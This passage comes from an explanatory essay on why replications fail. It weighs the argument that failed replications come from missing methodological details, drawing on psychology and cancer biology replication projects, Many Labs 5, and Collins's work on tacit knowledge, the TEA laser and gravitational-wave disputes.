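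Participants also bring different experience to the same task. Researchers at the University of Groningen repeated an experiment on naming pictures and reading words, and rated their replication as virtually identical to the original. The original participants regularly took part in similar experiments, while the Groningen participants were new to this kind of study and responded quite a bit more slowly. The researchers thought this could well explain why they didn't find the original effect. A methods section would rarely mention how much experience its participants had of being tested, and no program could reproduce it.

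The Many Labs results suggest that differences in setting and population often matter little. But the experiments had to fit into short sessions, and in the first study they also had to run in a web browser. An experiment that depends on a skilled interviewer or an unusual group of people could well be more sensitive to where it takes place.

### The 2026 replications

The later project is the largest of its kind so far. In 2026, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, reported replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields including psychology, economics, education and political science. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for the work to learn whether people and machines could predict which published claims would hold up.

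For 98 of the papers, the teams collected new data. For the other 66, they looked for existing data that the original researchers hadn't used, such as a later round of a survey. The teams working with existing data still had to work out how the original researchers had defined their variables and run their analysis.

Teams adapted the original materials when they could get them from the authors or online. They described their design, variables and analysis on a standard form, and one to three reviewers commented on it in a shared document. The reviewers judged whether the plan was clear, complete and a fair test of the claim. It was not their job to judge the original study or the plausibility of its finding.

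Original authors could comment on plans to collect new data. When a team planned to use existing data, the coordinators left the original authors out of the review, because the data were often public and an author might be tempted to run the test before approving the plan. Those authors could add a commentary afterwards.

Editors rejected 12 of the 283 plans that went through review. Reviews took an average of 7.5 days for new data and 19.5 days for existing data, whereas the cancer biology protocols spent an average of 19 weeks in review at a journal. The coordinators ran their own review system and paid reviewers. They gave each team $500 for an accepted plan, and another $100 if the team submitted the plan within a week of getting the study.

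The coordinators asked for a "good faith test" of the original claim, even if that meant changing the procedure. They took the idea from Nosek and Errington's definition of replication. Tyner and colleagues describe a 2009 study that used President Obama to test a claim about political behaviour. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again or the current president. If the claim is about how people respond to a sitting president, the team should probably switch. If it is about how people respond to a biracial leader, changing just that one name to Donald Trump would ruin the test.

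This freedom makes a sparse methods section easier to work with, but only if the team and its reviewers understand the claim well enough to know which details matter. The original paper may also be vague about which details those are.

Papers also often don't specify which version of Cohen's d they used to report the size of an effect. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of how much individual scores vary, and its versions differ in how they measure that variation. The coordinating team therefore recalculated every effect size it needed for planning, even when the paper reported one.

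A paper on leadership compared several statistical models of how its variables were related. It described the sixth model in the text but didn't show it in a diagram, and it labelled the seventh "Model 6". The replication team added code to test both. If it had relied on the labels, it could easily have missed one.

The replicators' own plans could be ambiguous too. One team thought it needed 44 participants, or 96 in the full sample, across all three groups. After collecting and analysing its first data, it found that those numbers referred to only one of the groups, so it amended the plan and recruited more people. This happened even though the project used a standard form and reviewers checked each plan for clarity.

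The division of labour in the first phase probably caught some problems of this kind. For replications with existing data, one person found and prepared the dataset, and another analysed it. The first person had to record how they had cleaned and merged the data and what each variable meant. If the record wasn't detailed enough, the second person was likely to notice before finishing the analysis. In the second phase, one person or team did both jobs.

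Counting each paper once, 49.3% of the replications found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The rate was 47.8% for papers that needed new data and 51.4% for those that didn't. This comparison can't isolate the effect of having to recreate a procedure, because the two groups contained different kinds of research and the studies that used existing data had smaller original effects.

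### Why psychology studies survive a thin methods section

In a computer-delivered study, the materials contain most of the protocol. A questionnaire file fixes the wording, the order of the questions and the response scale, whether or not the article mentions them. A working program also fixes the timing. An author can send these files to any number of teams, and rarely needs the kind of contract that delayed a plasmid in the cancer biology project for more than a year.

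The participants are also easier to replace. Many psychology studies use students or people who sign up online, and a replication can easily recruit more of them. In the 2026 project, the median sample size was 545 for the replications and 206 for the original studies. The coordinators capped the budget for collecting new data at $10,000 per project, less than a fifth of what the cancer biology team spent per paper.

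Some studies were less convenient to replicate. One required a survey of kindergarten teachers, so teams in Germany and Ireland contacted childcare facilities one by one, and the Irish team then followed its participants over three rounds of questions. Another laboratory had to program an experiment from scratch and buy new equipment for it. But the researchers could usually see what they needed to do, and doing it mostly took effort rather than special materials.

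A less reassuring reason is that a psychology team can guess a missing detail wrong and still finish the study. If a cancer laboratory guesses the wrong conditions for its cells, the cells may die or the tumours may never appear, and the team knows that something is wrong. But people will usually answer a question even if a psychologist has guessed its wording wrong, so the team still gets a full set of data. Some completed psychology replications may therefore contain wrong guesses that are harder to notice than those in cancer experiments. A high completion rate doesn't show that psychology papers describe their methods better than cancer papers do.

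### The studies that nobody tried

The psychology teams also chose their studies from a list, and they could leave the difficult ones on it.

| Project | Papers available | Papers taken up by a team | Papers with a completed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 158 | 111 | 98 |
| 2026 project, first phase | 600 | 202 | 139 |
| 2026 project, second phase | 900 | 25 | 25 |

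The Reproducibility Project's 98 papers yielded 100 replications, because two papers had two each. Teams completed replications for 88% of the 111 papers they took up, which looks far better than the cancer biology project's 50 out of 193 experiments, but this was only 62% of the papers on offer. Even that figure is slightly flattering, because the organisers had picked journals from areas of psychology where many studies were cheap and feasible to repeat.

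The coordinators judged 6 of the 47 unclaimed papers infeasible, for example because of the time or equipment they required, or because they depended on a historical event. The other 41 were open to any team, but none claimed them. Many needed unusual participants, such as macaques or people with autism, or equipment such as brain scanners and eye trackers. Incomplete methods do not appear among the reasons, but this is weak evidence that the methods were complete. A team usually discovers what a paper has left out when it tries to write a protocol, and no team got that far with these papers.

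In the second phase of the 2026 project, researchers who had worked on the first phase searched 900 papers for replications they could finish in the time left. They picked 25 and completed them all, a completion rate of 100%, or just under 3% if the papers they passed over are included. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well the 900 papers described their methods.

The first phase shows more of the replications that were never completed. About two-thirds of the 600 papers never had a team. Another 63 had a team that did not complete a replication, and in 37 of those cases the team never started work. The reasons included competing commitments, rejected plans, lack of time and the COVID-19 pandemic. Reviewers approved one plan to recruit people in person at hotels, but the hotels then closed for most of 2020. Seven registered replications ended because of the pandemic. Another 13 continued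 by moving some or all of their data collection online, which cancer laboratories could not have done for experiments on mice.

These choices changed the mix of research in the sample. Psychology made up about 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of those with a completed replication, while the shares of education and political science fell. Tyner and colleagues note that expensive studies could plausibly replicate better than cheap ones, worse, or about equally well. Papers from the two phases replicated at nearly the same rate, 49.5% and 48.0%, even though researchers had picked the second group for being feasible. But teams in the first phase had also chosen papers that suited them, so we can't tell from this comparison how often the papers no team chose would have replicated.

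## Did missing details cause the failed replications?

A psychology team that guesses a missing detail wrongly can still finish its study, so a wrong guess could make a true finding look false. Researchers who defend a finding after a failed replication often appeal to some such difference. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The replication differed from the original experiment in some detail, because the paper omitted it or the replication team changed it.
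2. The effect depends on that detail.
3. The failure is therefore no evidence against the original finding.

The first premise is almost always true, because no new experiment can match an old one in every respect. The second needs its own evidence, since pointing out a difference doesn't show that it changed the result.

The conclusion can be too strong even when both premises are true. Suppose an effect appears in American students but not in Italian ones. The original result may be sound, but if the paper made a claim about people in general, the failed replication in Italian students is evidence that the claim was too broad.

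### How far the results fell short

The Open Science Collaboration expressed each psychology effect as a correlation, where 0 means no effect and 1 is the largest possible. For the cancer project, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) mostly used Cohen's d, which has no upper limit. The two scales aren't comparable, but effects shrank a great deal on both.

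| | Psychology project | Cancer biology project |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effects tested again | 97 | 97 |
| Significant again, in the same direction | 36% | 43% |
| Share expected if the original effects were accurate | 92% | 87% |
| Typical original effect | 0.396 (mean) | 2.96 (median) |
| Typical replication effect | 0.198 (mean) | 0.43 (median) |
| Replications with a smaller effect than the original | 83% | 97% |

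The cancer column leaves out effects that the papers showed only as images, as well as null effects, where the original authors found no meaningful difference. Errington and colleagues judged 112 positive and null effects on five criteria, and counted a replication as successful if it met at least three. By that standard, 40% of positive effects and 80% of null effects replicated, or 46% overall.

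A replication that falls short of statistical significance may be inconclusive rather than a failure. *Evaluating Replications* (Simonsohn, 2016) points out that an imprecise result can be compatible with both a real effect and no effect. It estimates that about 40% of the psychology findings replicated, about 30% failed to replicate, and about 30% had inconclusive replications. That leaves fewer failures to explain, but it doesn't explain why the average effect in the replications was half the original size.

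Publication bias could explain why replications find smaller effects. In a study with 76 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, any study of that size with a significant positive result will report a correlation more than twice as large. Journals mostly publish significant results, so even a replication that copies the original procedure exactly will tend to find a smaller effect.

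The psychology results fit this explanation. When the original p-value was below 0.001, which indicates strong evidence, 63% of the replications were significant. When it was above 0.04, only 2 of 11 were. However, a strong effect might also persist after a change in procedure that would eliminate a weak one, so this pattern doesn't rule out missing details as a cause of the failures.

### Gilbert and colleagues' objection

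Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, argued that the psychology project gave no evidence of a replication crisis. One of their main complaints was that many replications had departed from the original studies. They gave six examples:

- A study measured Americans' attitudes towards African Americans, and the replication team tested Italians.
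- A study asked college students to imagine a professor calling on them, and the replication team used people who had never been to college.
- A study asked students who commuted to choose between apartments a short or long drive from campus, and the replication team used students who didn't commute.
- A study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication team asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.
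- A study asked young children to find targets on a large screen, and the replication team gave older children an easier task on a small screen.
- A study tested the wording of a charity appeal posted to Koreans, and the replication team sent 771,408 emails to people all over the world, almost none of whom responded.

Most of these were changes that the teams knew about, such as replacing military service with a honeymoon, rather than gaps in a methods section. The examples are still relevant to missing details, because a wrong guess about a missing detail also changes the experiment, and either kind of change might be enough to lose the effect.

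Gilbert and colleagues then estimated how many replications would fail if every original finding were true. They used the first Many Labs study, in which 36 samples of participants went through the same experiments. They treated each sample's result as an original finding and counted how often the other samples' results fell inside its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effect sizes compatible with its data). This happened 65.5% of the time, so they concluded that more than 34 of 100 true findings should fail to replicate.

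Gilbert and colleagues' most direct evidence that the changes mattered was the link between endorsement and success. The psychology project had recorded whether the original authors endorsed each protocol before the replication began. Replications with an endorsed protocol succeeded 59.7% of the time, and those without one 15.4% of the time. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the changes had made replications more likely to fail, instead of just adding noise. They also noted that the uncertainty around the 59.7% figure was wide enough to include 65.5%, the rate expected if every original finding were true, although they thought it unlikely that all of them were.

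### The replicators' answer

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied for the project in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*. They noted that the original researchers had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes on the list, and that a fourth study, the one with Italian participants, had replicated successfully.

They also explained that the unendorsed group included 11 studies whose authors had raised concerns and 18 whose authors had never responded, which is not evidence of a bad protocol. Authors who privately doubted a finding may also have been less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. Gilbert and colleagues had acknowledged that possibility, and the comparison alone could not rule it out.

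Anderson and colleagues' objection to the 65.5% benchmark seems even stronger. When two Many Labs samples disagreed, the second was about as likely to have the larger effect as the smaller one. In the psychology project, when a replication disagreed with the original study, the replication almost always had the smaller effect. Only 5% of the replications had a confidence interval entirely above the original effect. Chance variation between laboratories would not produce such a one-sided result.

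Lakens (2016), a psychologist who had contributed to the project, made the related criticism that how often a replication falls inside the original study's interval depends on both sample sizes and publication bias, as well as on changes of procedure. A benchmark taken from Many Labs therefore can't isolate the effect of those changes.

Gilbert and colleagues answered in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment* that the changes could explain why the replications had smaller effects. This is reasonable in principle. If experimenters choose materials because they work well on local students, moving the experiment elsewhere will weaken the effect more often than it strengthens it. But the argument requires evidence that the changes systematically weakened the effects. Variation between Many Labs samples can't provide that, so the argument depends mainly on the endorsement figures.

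The two sides also disagreed about who should judge whether a replication was faithful. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that ratings of how closely each replication resembled the original had almost no relationship with success (a correlation of 0.015). Gilbert and colleagues replied that the replication teams had rated their own work. The team that used the honeymoon story, for example, had called its study "extremely similar" to the original.

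Their other example was a study in which White students at Stanford University watched a video of four Stanford students discussing admissions. One White speaker made offensive comments about affirmative action. Viewers looked longer at the only Black speaker when they believed he could hear the comments. The replication team showed the same English-language video to students in Amsterdam, acknowledged that these students' cultural background was totally different, and still rated the replication "virtually identical".

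The team had also run two versions at a small college in Massachusetts. One, which used a video with all references to Stanford edited out, came close to the original result. The project's published total counted only the Amsterdam version. This is probably Gilbert and colleagues' best example, because the replicators themselves had suspected that a particular difference mattered and tried removing it.

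Simonsohn took no position on whether any of the changes had altered a result, but noted that readers couldn't have learned about them from the 2015 article. Neither the article nor its 26-page supplement mentioned the differences that Gilbert and colleagues described. Readers needed some of these details to judge the report, but had to look them up in the individual protocols online.

### Is the trouble that some effects depend on context?

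A few months later, Van Bavel and colleagues took a more systematic approach in *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility* (2016). They asked psychologists to rate how much each of the 100 findings was likely to depend on time, place and people. *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can’t Prove Anything*, an article from the American science education group NCSE, gives Van Bavel's example. An advertisement for a "color-blind work environment" might affect African Americans differently in 1960s Alabama than in 2000s Atlanta, but how people perceive the shapes and colours of abstract objects probably wouldn't change much.

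Studies with higher ratings replicated less often (correlation −0.23). According to the news site Science 2.0, the ratings still predicted whether a study would replicate after the researchers adjusted for effect size and statistical power (the chance that a study will detect a real effect).

In *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Inbar showed that the pattern could come from a difference between two branches of psychology. The raters judged social psychology to be much more dependent on context than cognitive psychology, which studies processes such as memory and perception. Social psychology studies also replicated less often (28% against 53%). Within each branch, the correlation between context dependence and replication was close to zero, at −0.08 for social psychology and −0.04 for cognitive psychology.

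Van Bavel and colleagues had tested whether the relationship differed between the branches and found that it didn't. Inbar used the example of beards and height to explain why that test was not enough. Across a whole population, people with beards are taller on average, because men are more likely to have beards and tend to be taller. But beards might have nothing to do with height among men alone or among women alone. A test for a difference between the two groups would then find none, because the relationship would be absent in both.

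Inbar acknowledged that social psychology may replicate less often because it depends more on context. But social and cognitive psychology also differ in other ways. For example, cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under every condition, which makes an effect easier to detect. We can't tell from the ratings which difference explains social psychology's lower replication rate.

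Experiments repeated in many laboratories test the role of context more directly. If context often decided whether an effect appeared, the same script should succeed in some laboratories and fail in others. The earlier Many Labs studies found little of this variation. *Kinds of Replication* cites a broader analysis of 68 effects, each replicated in several laboratories, in which most effects varied little or not at all between laboratories. However, comparing laboratories can't expose a mistake in a script they all share.

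### Repairing the protocols and trying again

Anderson and colleagues had suggested that a better test would be to revise the unendorsed protocols and run the studies again. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) did this for 10 of the 11 studies whose authors had raised concerns in advance. The team couldn't recruit enough laboratories for the eleventh. Only one of the 11 had replicated the first time, so if correctable mistakes often caused replications to fail, these studies were a good place to find them.

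For each study, the researchers rebuilt the old replication protocol, then revised it to address the original authors' objections and submitted the revised version to a journal for review. The original authors reviewed many of the revised protocols, and other experts did so when the original authors were unavailable or unwilling. The researchers tried to make every change that the reviewers considered important and that the team had the resources to make. Some changes brought the study closer to the original, while others adapted it to the new participants.

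Laboratories then ran both versions, using the old protocols as a control. In half of the studies, the researchers could assign participants at random to one protocol or the other. If both versions had succeeded, the first failures would probably have come from small samples or from something about the first teams, whereas success with only the revised version would have meant that the old protocol caused the failures.

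The project tested 13,955 participants at 59 sites. The median total sample per finding was about 1,280, compared with 76 in the original studies. Brian Nosek, who had led the psychology project, also helped organise this one, so he had a stake in the outcome. As a safeguard, the organisers drafted their summary article and sent it for review before they knew most of the results.

The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies and 0.11 in the first replications. In the new data it was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones. Ebersole and colleagues estimated the average improvement from the revised protocols in two ways and got 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.04) and 0.014 (−0.02 to 0.05). Even an improvement of 0.05, the top of the higher interval, would have closed only about a sixth of the gap between the old protocols' median correlation and that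 of the original studies.

The ten studies included the study with the Stanford video and four of Gilbert and colleagues' six examples. The table shows the correlations for those five and one other. A negative correlation means the effect went in the opposite direction to the original.

| Subject of the study | Main change in the revised protocol | Original | Old protocol | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
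| Racial attitudes | Americans instead of Italians | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| Imagining a professor calling on you | Students at elite universities instead of online workers | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Reconciling after a conflict | A story about having to move out of a shared home instead of a honeymoon | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Children finding targets | 3-year-olds only, a larger screen and different comparison pictures | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
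| Looking at the Black speaker after offensive remarks | A video about affirmative action beforehand | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Offers to happy and angry negotiators | No participants with previous courses in psychology or economics | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

In the study of American racial attitudes, the effect was significantly lower with American participants than with Italians, and it was in the wrong direction. Using Italians had looked like one of the clearest mistakes on Gilbert and colleagues' list. Ebersole and colleagues suspect that the effect is weaker than the original study suggested or doesn't exist, or that the social context has changed since 2008.

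The honeymoon study gives the most support to the argument that missing details caused the failed replications. The experts wanted a story that participants could relate to more easily, so the researchers wrote one about a student whose roommate had found someone else to share the rent. The new story produced a significantly larger effect than the honeymoon story, but still only a third of the original effect. Even if none of the revisions mattered, at least one of the ten studies would show a difference this significant by chance about 11% of the time.

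The results of these two studies moved in opposite directions, and averaging across ten studies partly hides this. Some revisions may really have changed the results. But if expert advice sometimes strengthens an effect and sometimes weakens it, a lack of that advice can't explain why nearly all the first replications found smaller effects.

The negotiation study also had a noticeably larger effect with the revised protocol. Excluding people who had studied psychology or economics is the kind of detail a replication team might miss. However, only 119 people completed the revised version, and chance could easily have produced the difference between the protocols.

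For the study with the Stanford video, neither protocol gave a significant result by itself, but the original and all the replications together gave clear evidence of an effect. The effect was smaller than in the original study, and about the same size whether or not participants had first watched a video about affirmative action, so unfamiliarity with the topic doesn't seem to have been the problem. The simplest explanation is that the effect is real but weaker than first reported, so small replications often missed it.

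Two of the ten revised protocols produced a statistically significant effect, while none of the old ones did. But for one of those two findings, the difference between the old and revised protocols was far from significant. Ebersole and colleagues also gave descriptions of both protocols to 31 researchers, who bet on the results. The market prices implied that about 3 of the 10 findings would replicate with either version, so the bettors had not expected the revisions to help much.

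An earlier project, Many Labs 4, also tried to measure the value of expert advice. Some laboratories followed a protocol written with advice from the original authors, while others wrote their own. Ebersole and colleagues explain that laboratories found little sign of the effect with either type of protocol. The project therefore couldn't show whether the original authors' advice would help replicate an effect that does exist.

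### Did help from the authors matter in cancer biology?

The cancer biology team could only compare experiments whose original authors had helped a lot with those whose authors had helped less, because it never ran an old and a revised protocol side by side. If missing details caused many of the failures, good clarifications should have made success more likely.

Errington and colleagues looked for a link between a replication's success and five features: whether the original authors had shared materials, how good their clarifications were, whether the experiment used animals, whether a contract laboratory carried it out, and whether a university's shared research facility carried it out. None had a consistent, statistically significant association with success.

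This is weaker evidence than Many Labs 5. The 97 positive effects in the analysis came from only 19 papers, and the five features overlapped, so their influences were hard to separate. The analysis also left out the experiments that the team never completed, which may have had the worst gaps. When authors sent little information, reviewers or the replicating laboratory might have supplied the missing detail, which would have hidden the benefit of a helpful author.

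The size of the original effect was a better predictor of whether a replication would succeed. Only 12% of the positive effects in animal experiments were significant again, compared with 54% in experiments without animals. The original animal effects were much smaller, and Errington and colleagues think this probably explains the difference.

The replications also had a known difference in procedure that could count against the original findings. The completed replications included 15 animal experiments. None of the original reports of those experiments mentioned blinding, which means keeping experimenters from knowing which animals received the treatment, and only one mentioned assigning animals to groups at random. The replication teams reported blinding for 5 of the 15 and random assignment for 13.

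Both precautions help prevent experimenters from creating an effect by accident, for example by giving a treatment to the healthier mice. Suppose an original experiment found an effect without these precautions, and a replication that used them did not. The replication differed from the original in a detail that mattered, so both premises of the argument are true. But the failure is still good evidence against the finding. Errington and colleagues couldn't test whether this had happened, because so few of the original papers reported either precaution.

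### Details that nobody knew about

Many Labs 5 counts strongly against the argument that replications failed because of protocol mistakes experts had flagged in advance, at least for the ten findings it tested. The effects stayed small after the researchers acted on the experts' objections. Even if correcting such mistakes had turned all ten failures among the 11 disputed studies into successes, the psychology project's overall success rate would have risen only from 36% to about 46%.

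But experts can only correct problems they know about. A finding might depend on something that neither the original authors nor the reviewers noticed, as Otto Loewi's frog experiment depended on the season. Christopher Chartier, who worked on Many Labs 5, allowed for this possibility in the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due* (2020), saying that if the ten effects are real, researchers have yet to discover what it takes to produce them.

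A finding defended this way may be real, but if nobody can describe the conditions that produce the effect, nobody can use it or predict when it will appear. The original paper has then shown much less than it seemed to.

People can also easily think of an unknown condition to explain a failed replication. *Are we truly special and unique?* describes an unsuccessful attempt in Spain to repeat an American experiment on how reminders of death affect people. Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might not fear death as much as Americans do. The researchers couldn't rule this out, though they thought it unlikely. Such a suggestion is useful if it leads to an experiment comparing Spaniards with Americans, but until someone does that experiment, it is only a possible explanation.

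Replicators can make self-serving choices too. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, warned that ordinary flexibility in design and analysis makes it easy to publish a false failure that looks rigorous. Registering the analysis in advance, as the large projects did, removes much of the freedom to choose a convenient result afterwards. It does less to prevent poor design, so outside review of the protocol matters.

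The tests also provide little evidence about how much skill a replication requires, because even the old protocols in Many Labs 5 came from competent researchers who had sought the original materials. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, examined 176 replications by less experienced researchers, students in a graduate methods course, and judged 49% successful. That is no worse than the professionals' success rate in the psychology project, but the students repeated different studies, so the comparison is loose. As in the larger projects, original findings with bigger effects replicated more often.

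The most serious limit of Many Labs 5 is its choice of studies, nearly all of which had already failed to replicate once. If an effect doesn't exist, no protocol can produce it, so testing it can't show whether better instructions help. Hans IJzerman, another member of the team, suggested starting instead with findings that are known to replicate but have complicated methods. Researchers could then remove details from the protocol and see when the effect disappears.

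## Can a written protocol ever be complete?

IJzerman's idea of removing details from a protocol until the effect disappears works only if someone can first list the details. Some philosophers and sociologists of science doubt this. They argue that experimenters rely on knowledge they have never put into words, and that some of it may be impossible to express.

### Tacit knowledge

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi was the first to write about scientists' tacit knowledge, according to the sociologist Harry Collins (2001). Polanyi's slogan was "we can know more than we can tell", and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and physicists have a formula for how sharp the turn must be at a given speed and angle of lean. Most cyclists have never heard of the formula, and nobody learns to ride by studying it.

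The example shows that people can have a skill without being able to describe it, but not that a useful description is impossible. Collins came close to this stronger claim in his early work, arguing that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible to formulate. For example, a pupil learning to solve equations must already understand that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, whatever the day or the temperature. The pupil must also understand that *x* can be a different number in the next problem. Such a list could go on forever and still not tell the pupil how to use *x* in a new case.

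If Collins is right, no protocol can contain everything its reader needs to know. The omissions cause trouble only when the reader doesn't know something the writer took for granted. A recipe for boiled eggs, for example, works because cooks already know what boiling water looks like.

In 2001 Collins sorted the knowledge that fails to pass between laboratories into five kinds:

- **Concealed:** experimenters keep a trick to themselves, or the journal has no room for it.
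- **Mismatched in salience:** two laboratories pay attention to different variables, so neither asks the other the right question.
- **Ostensive:** people can learn it by being shown, but not from words or pictures.
- **Unrecognised:** experimenters do something in a particular way without realising that it matters, and visitors may pick up the habit without noticing.
- **Uncognised:** people do it without knowing how, as when they speak in grammatical sentences.

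Only the ostensive and uncognised kinds of tacit knowledge limit what authors can write. Authors could publish a trick they had concealed, and they could describe a neglected variable or an unnoticed habit in a sentence once somebody had spotted it.

### Copying the TEA laser

Collins's best-known evidence comes from a study of physicists trying to copy a new laser. In January 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. It became known as the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. It was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

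In the summer of 1971, Collins (1974, *The TEA Set*) found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on somebody who had worked in one. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

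Even a visit was often not enough, because the laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how they worked. Whether one laser worked depended on the inductance of its transformer, which physicists then considered insignificant. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory noticed this only because of his previous experience.

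The electrodes caused the opposite problem. The laboratory that had designed them supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossibly difficult, and Collins estimates that it could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to others. A second British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

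Not all of this was tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. The universities were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything more. One said that he told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Researchers published the early articles mainly to establish that they had been first. So the study shows that the published descriptions were inadequate, but it can't show how much better they would have been if everyone had tried to write everything down.

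Collins mentions a later article that came much closer to being complete, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American laboratory decided to follow it, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. After the call, it switched from aluminium to graphite electrodes. Collins didn't yet know whether the laboratory's laser would work.

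### The experimenter's regress

The laser builders at least knew when they had succeeded. Collins acknowledged in *Changing Order* (1985) that everyone accepted vaporising concrete as a test of a laser, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. He thought that replication faced a much deeper problem when scientists disagreed about the right result, and he called this problem the experimenter's regress.

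His main example was the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, quotes the central passage, which has roughly these steps:

1. Physicists want to know whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, so they need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a signal if such waves are reaching the Earth, and no signal if they aren't.
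4. To know which result is correct, the physicists must already know what they built the detector to find out.

The same circularity can arise whenever a replication fails. The original finding may have been false, or the second team may have done the experiment badly. If the only sign of a competent experiment is that it gives the right result, no one can tell from the failure alone which explanation is correct.

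In 1969, Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed to have detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar, fitted with crystals that turned its vibrations into electrical signals. He reported about seven peaks a day in these signals, far more than theories of the universe could easily explain. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

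Collins asked the scientists how they decided whom to believe. Besides technical arguments, they mentioned the experimenters' honesty and personality, the prestige of their universities, and even their nationality. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter, and that the physicists had ended the dispute by a kind of negotiation. Feiten points out that scientists may consult reputations even when better criteria are available, so their doing so doesn't show that there were none.

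Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, argued that the better criteria did exist. He co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), so its account of the dispute is his side of it. Weber's critics had exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed each other's results. When Weber objected to their analysis method, they applied his to their own data and still found no waves. They also sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, which Weber could not do with his own detector and analysis. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced false matches between his two detectors. He had even reported matches between recordings made four hours apart.

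Collins answers that a test pulse can validate a detector only if it shakes the bar the way a gravitational wave would. One physicist did object that the pulse acted on one end of the bar, while a wave would act on all of it. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept the test. Franklin replied that the case was unusual, since in most physics experiments nobody seriously doubts that the test signal is a fair substitute for the real one.

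Collins and Franklin may disagree less than their exchange suggests. On his website, Collins denies that he ever argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Franklin seems to have the stronger argument on the Weber case, because the critics had several independent checks and Weber failed most of them.

The regress is still a useful warning about experiments that have no such check. Authors can supply one by stating an intermediate result that a competent laboratory should get whether or not the main finding is true. The cancer biology team did this for its glioblastoma experiment by requiring 80% of the cells to carry a working gene before any went into mice. If a laboratory meets the benchmark but doesn't find the effect, critics can't so easily blame a lack of skill.

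Researchers still have to use judgement, however. For *Replication after Collins* (2026), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues observed psychologists carrying out replications. They report that the work prompts researchers to reflect on what counts as the same experiment and the same result.

### Stirring or rocking

Even highly skilled laboratories can miss the detail that makes their results differ. *Sorting Out the FACS* (Hines et al., 2014) describes a collaboration between two laboratories, one on the west coast of the United States and one on the east coast. Both separated cells from human breast tissue with a machine that sorts cells by their surface marker molecules. They used seemingly identical methods, reagents and specimens, but each consistently failed to reproduce the other's cell profiles.

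The laboratories spent more than a year looking for the cause and found it when their scientists worked side by side on the same tissue. Before sorting, both laboratories used enzymes to break the tissue into single cells. One stirred the mixture vigorously, while the other rocked it gently for much longer.

It is easy to see afterwards why this step could matter. *Of Mice and Women* explains that the enzymes can cut off the markers the machine looks for, so some cells appear to lack a marker they had in the body. *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation* reports similar trouble with mouse tissue. Slow overnight digestion gave consistent results, but published fast methods released very few of one important cell type. The paper concludes only that the fast methods are hard to make work without every detail from the original authors, not that they fail.

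The stirring was an example of what Collins calls mismatched salience, and the scientists discovered the difference only through a personal visit. But once they had found it, they could describe it in one sentence. The case is good evidence that authors don't know which details to include, but it is weak evidence that those details can't be put into words.

### Three laboratories and their worms

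Lithgow, Driscoll and Phillips set out to test whether chemicals could lengthen the lives of *Caenorhabditis* worms, using 22 strains from three species. They wanted matching results from their three laboratories, so they bought the same incubators, used the same batches of materials and wrote strict rules for handling the worms.

*A long journey to reproducible results* (2017) describes an hour-long teleconference between laboratories about how to pick up a worm and move it to a new plate. Some batches of worms lived a full day longer if the technician was gentle, which is a lot for an animal that lives about 20 days. After the laboratories agreed on a technique, their results still differed by three days. It turned out that one counted a worm's age from when the egg hatched and the others from when it was laid.

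Handling the worms looks like the kind of bodily skill Polanyi had in mind. But the larger discrepancy came from an ambiguous word, "age", which any of the laboratories could have defined in one line.

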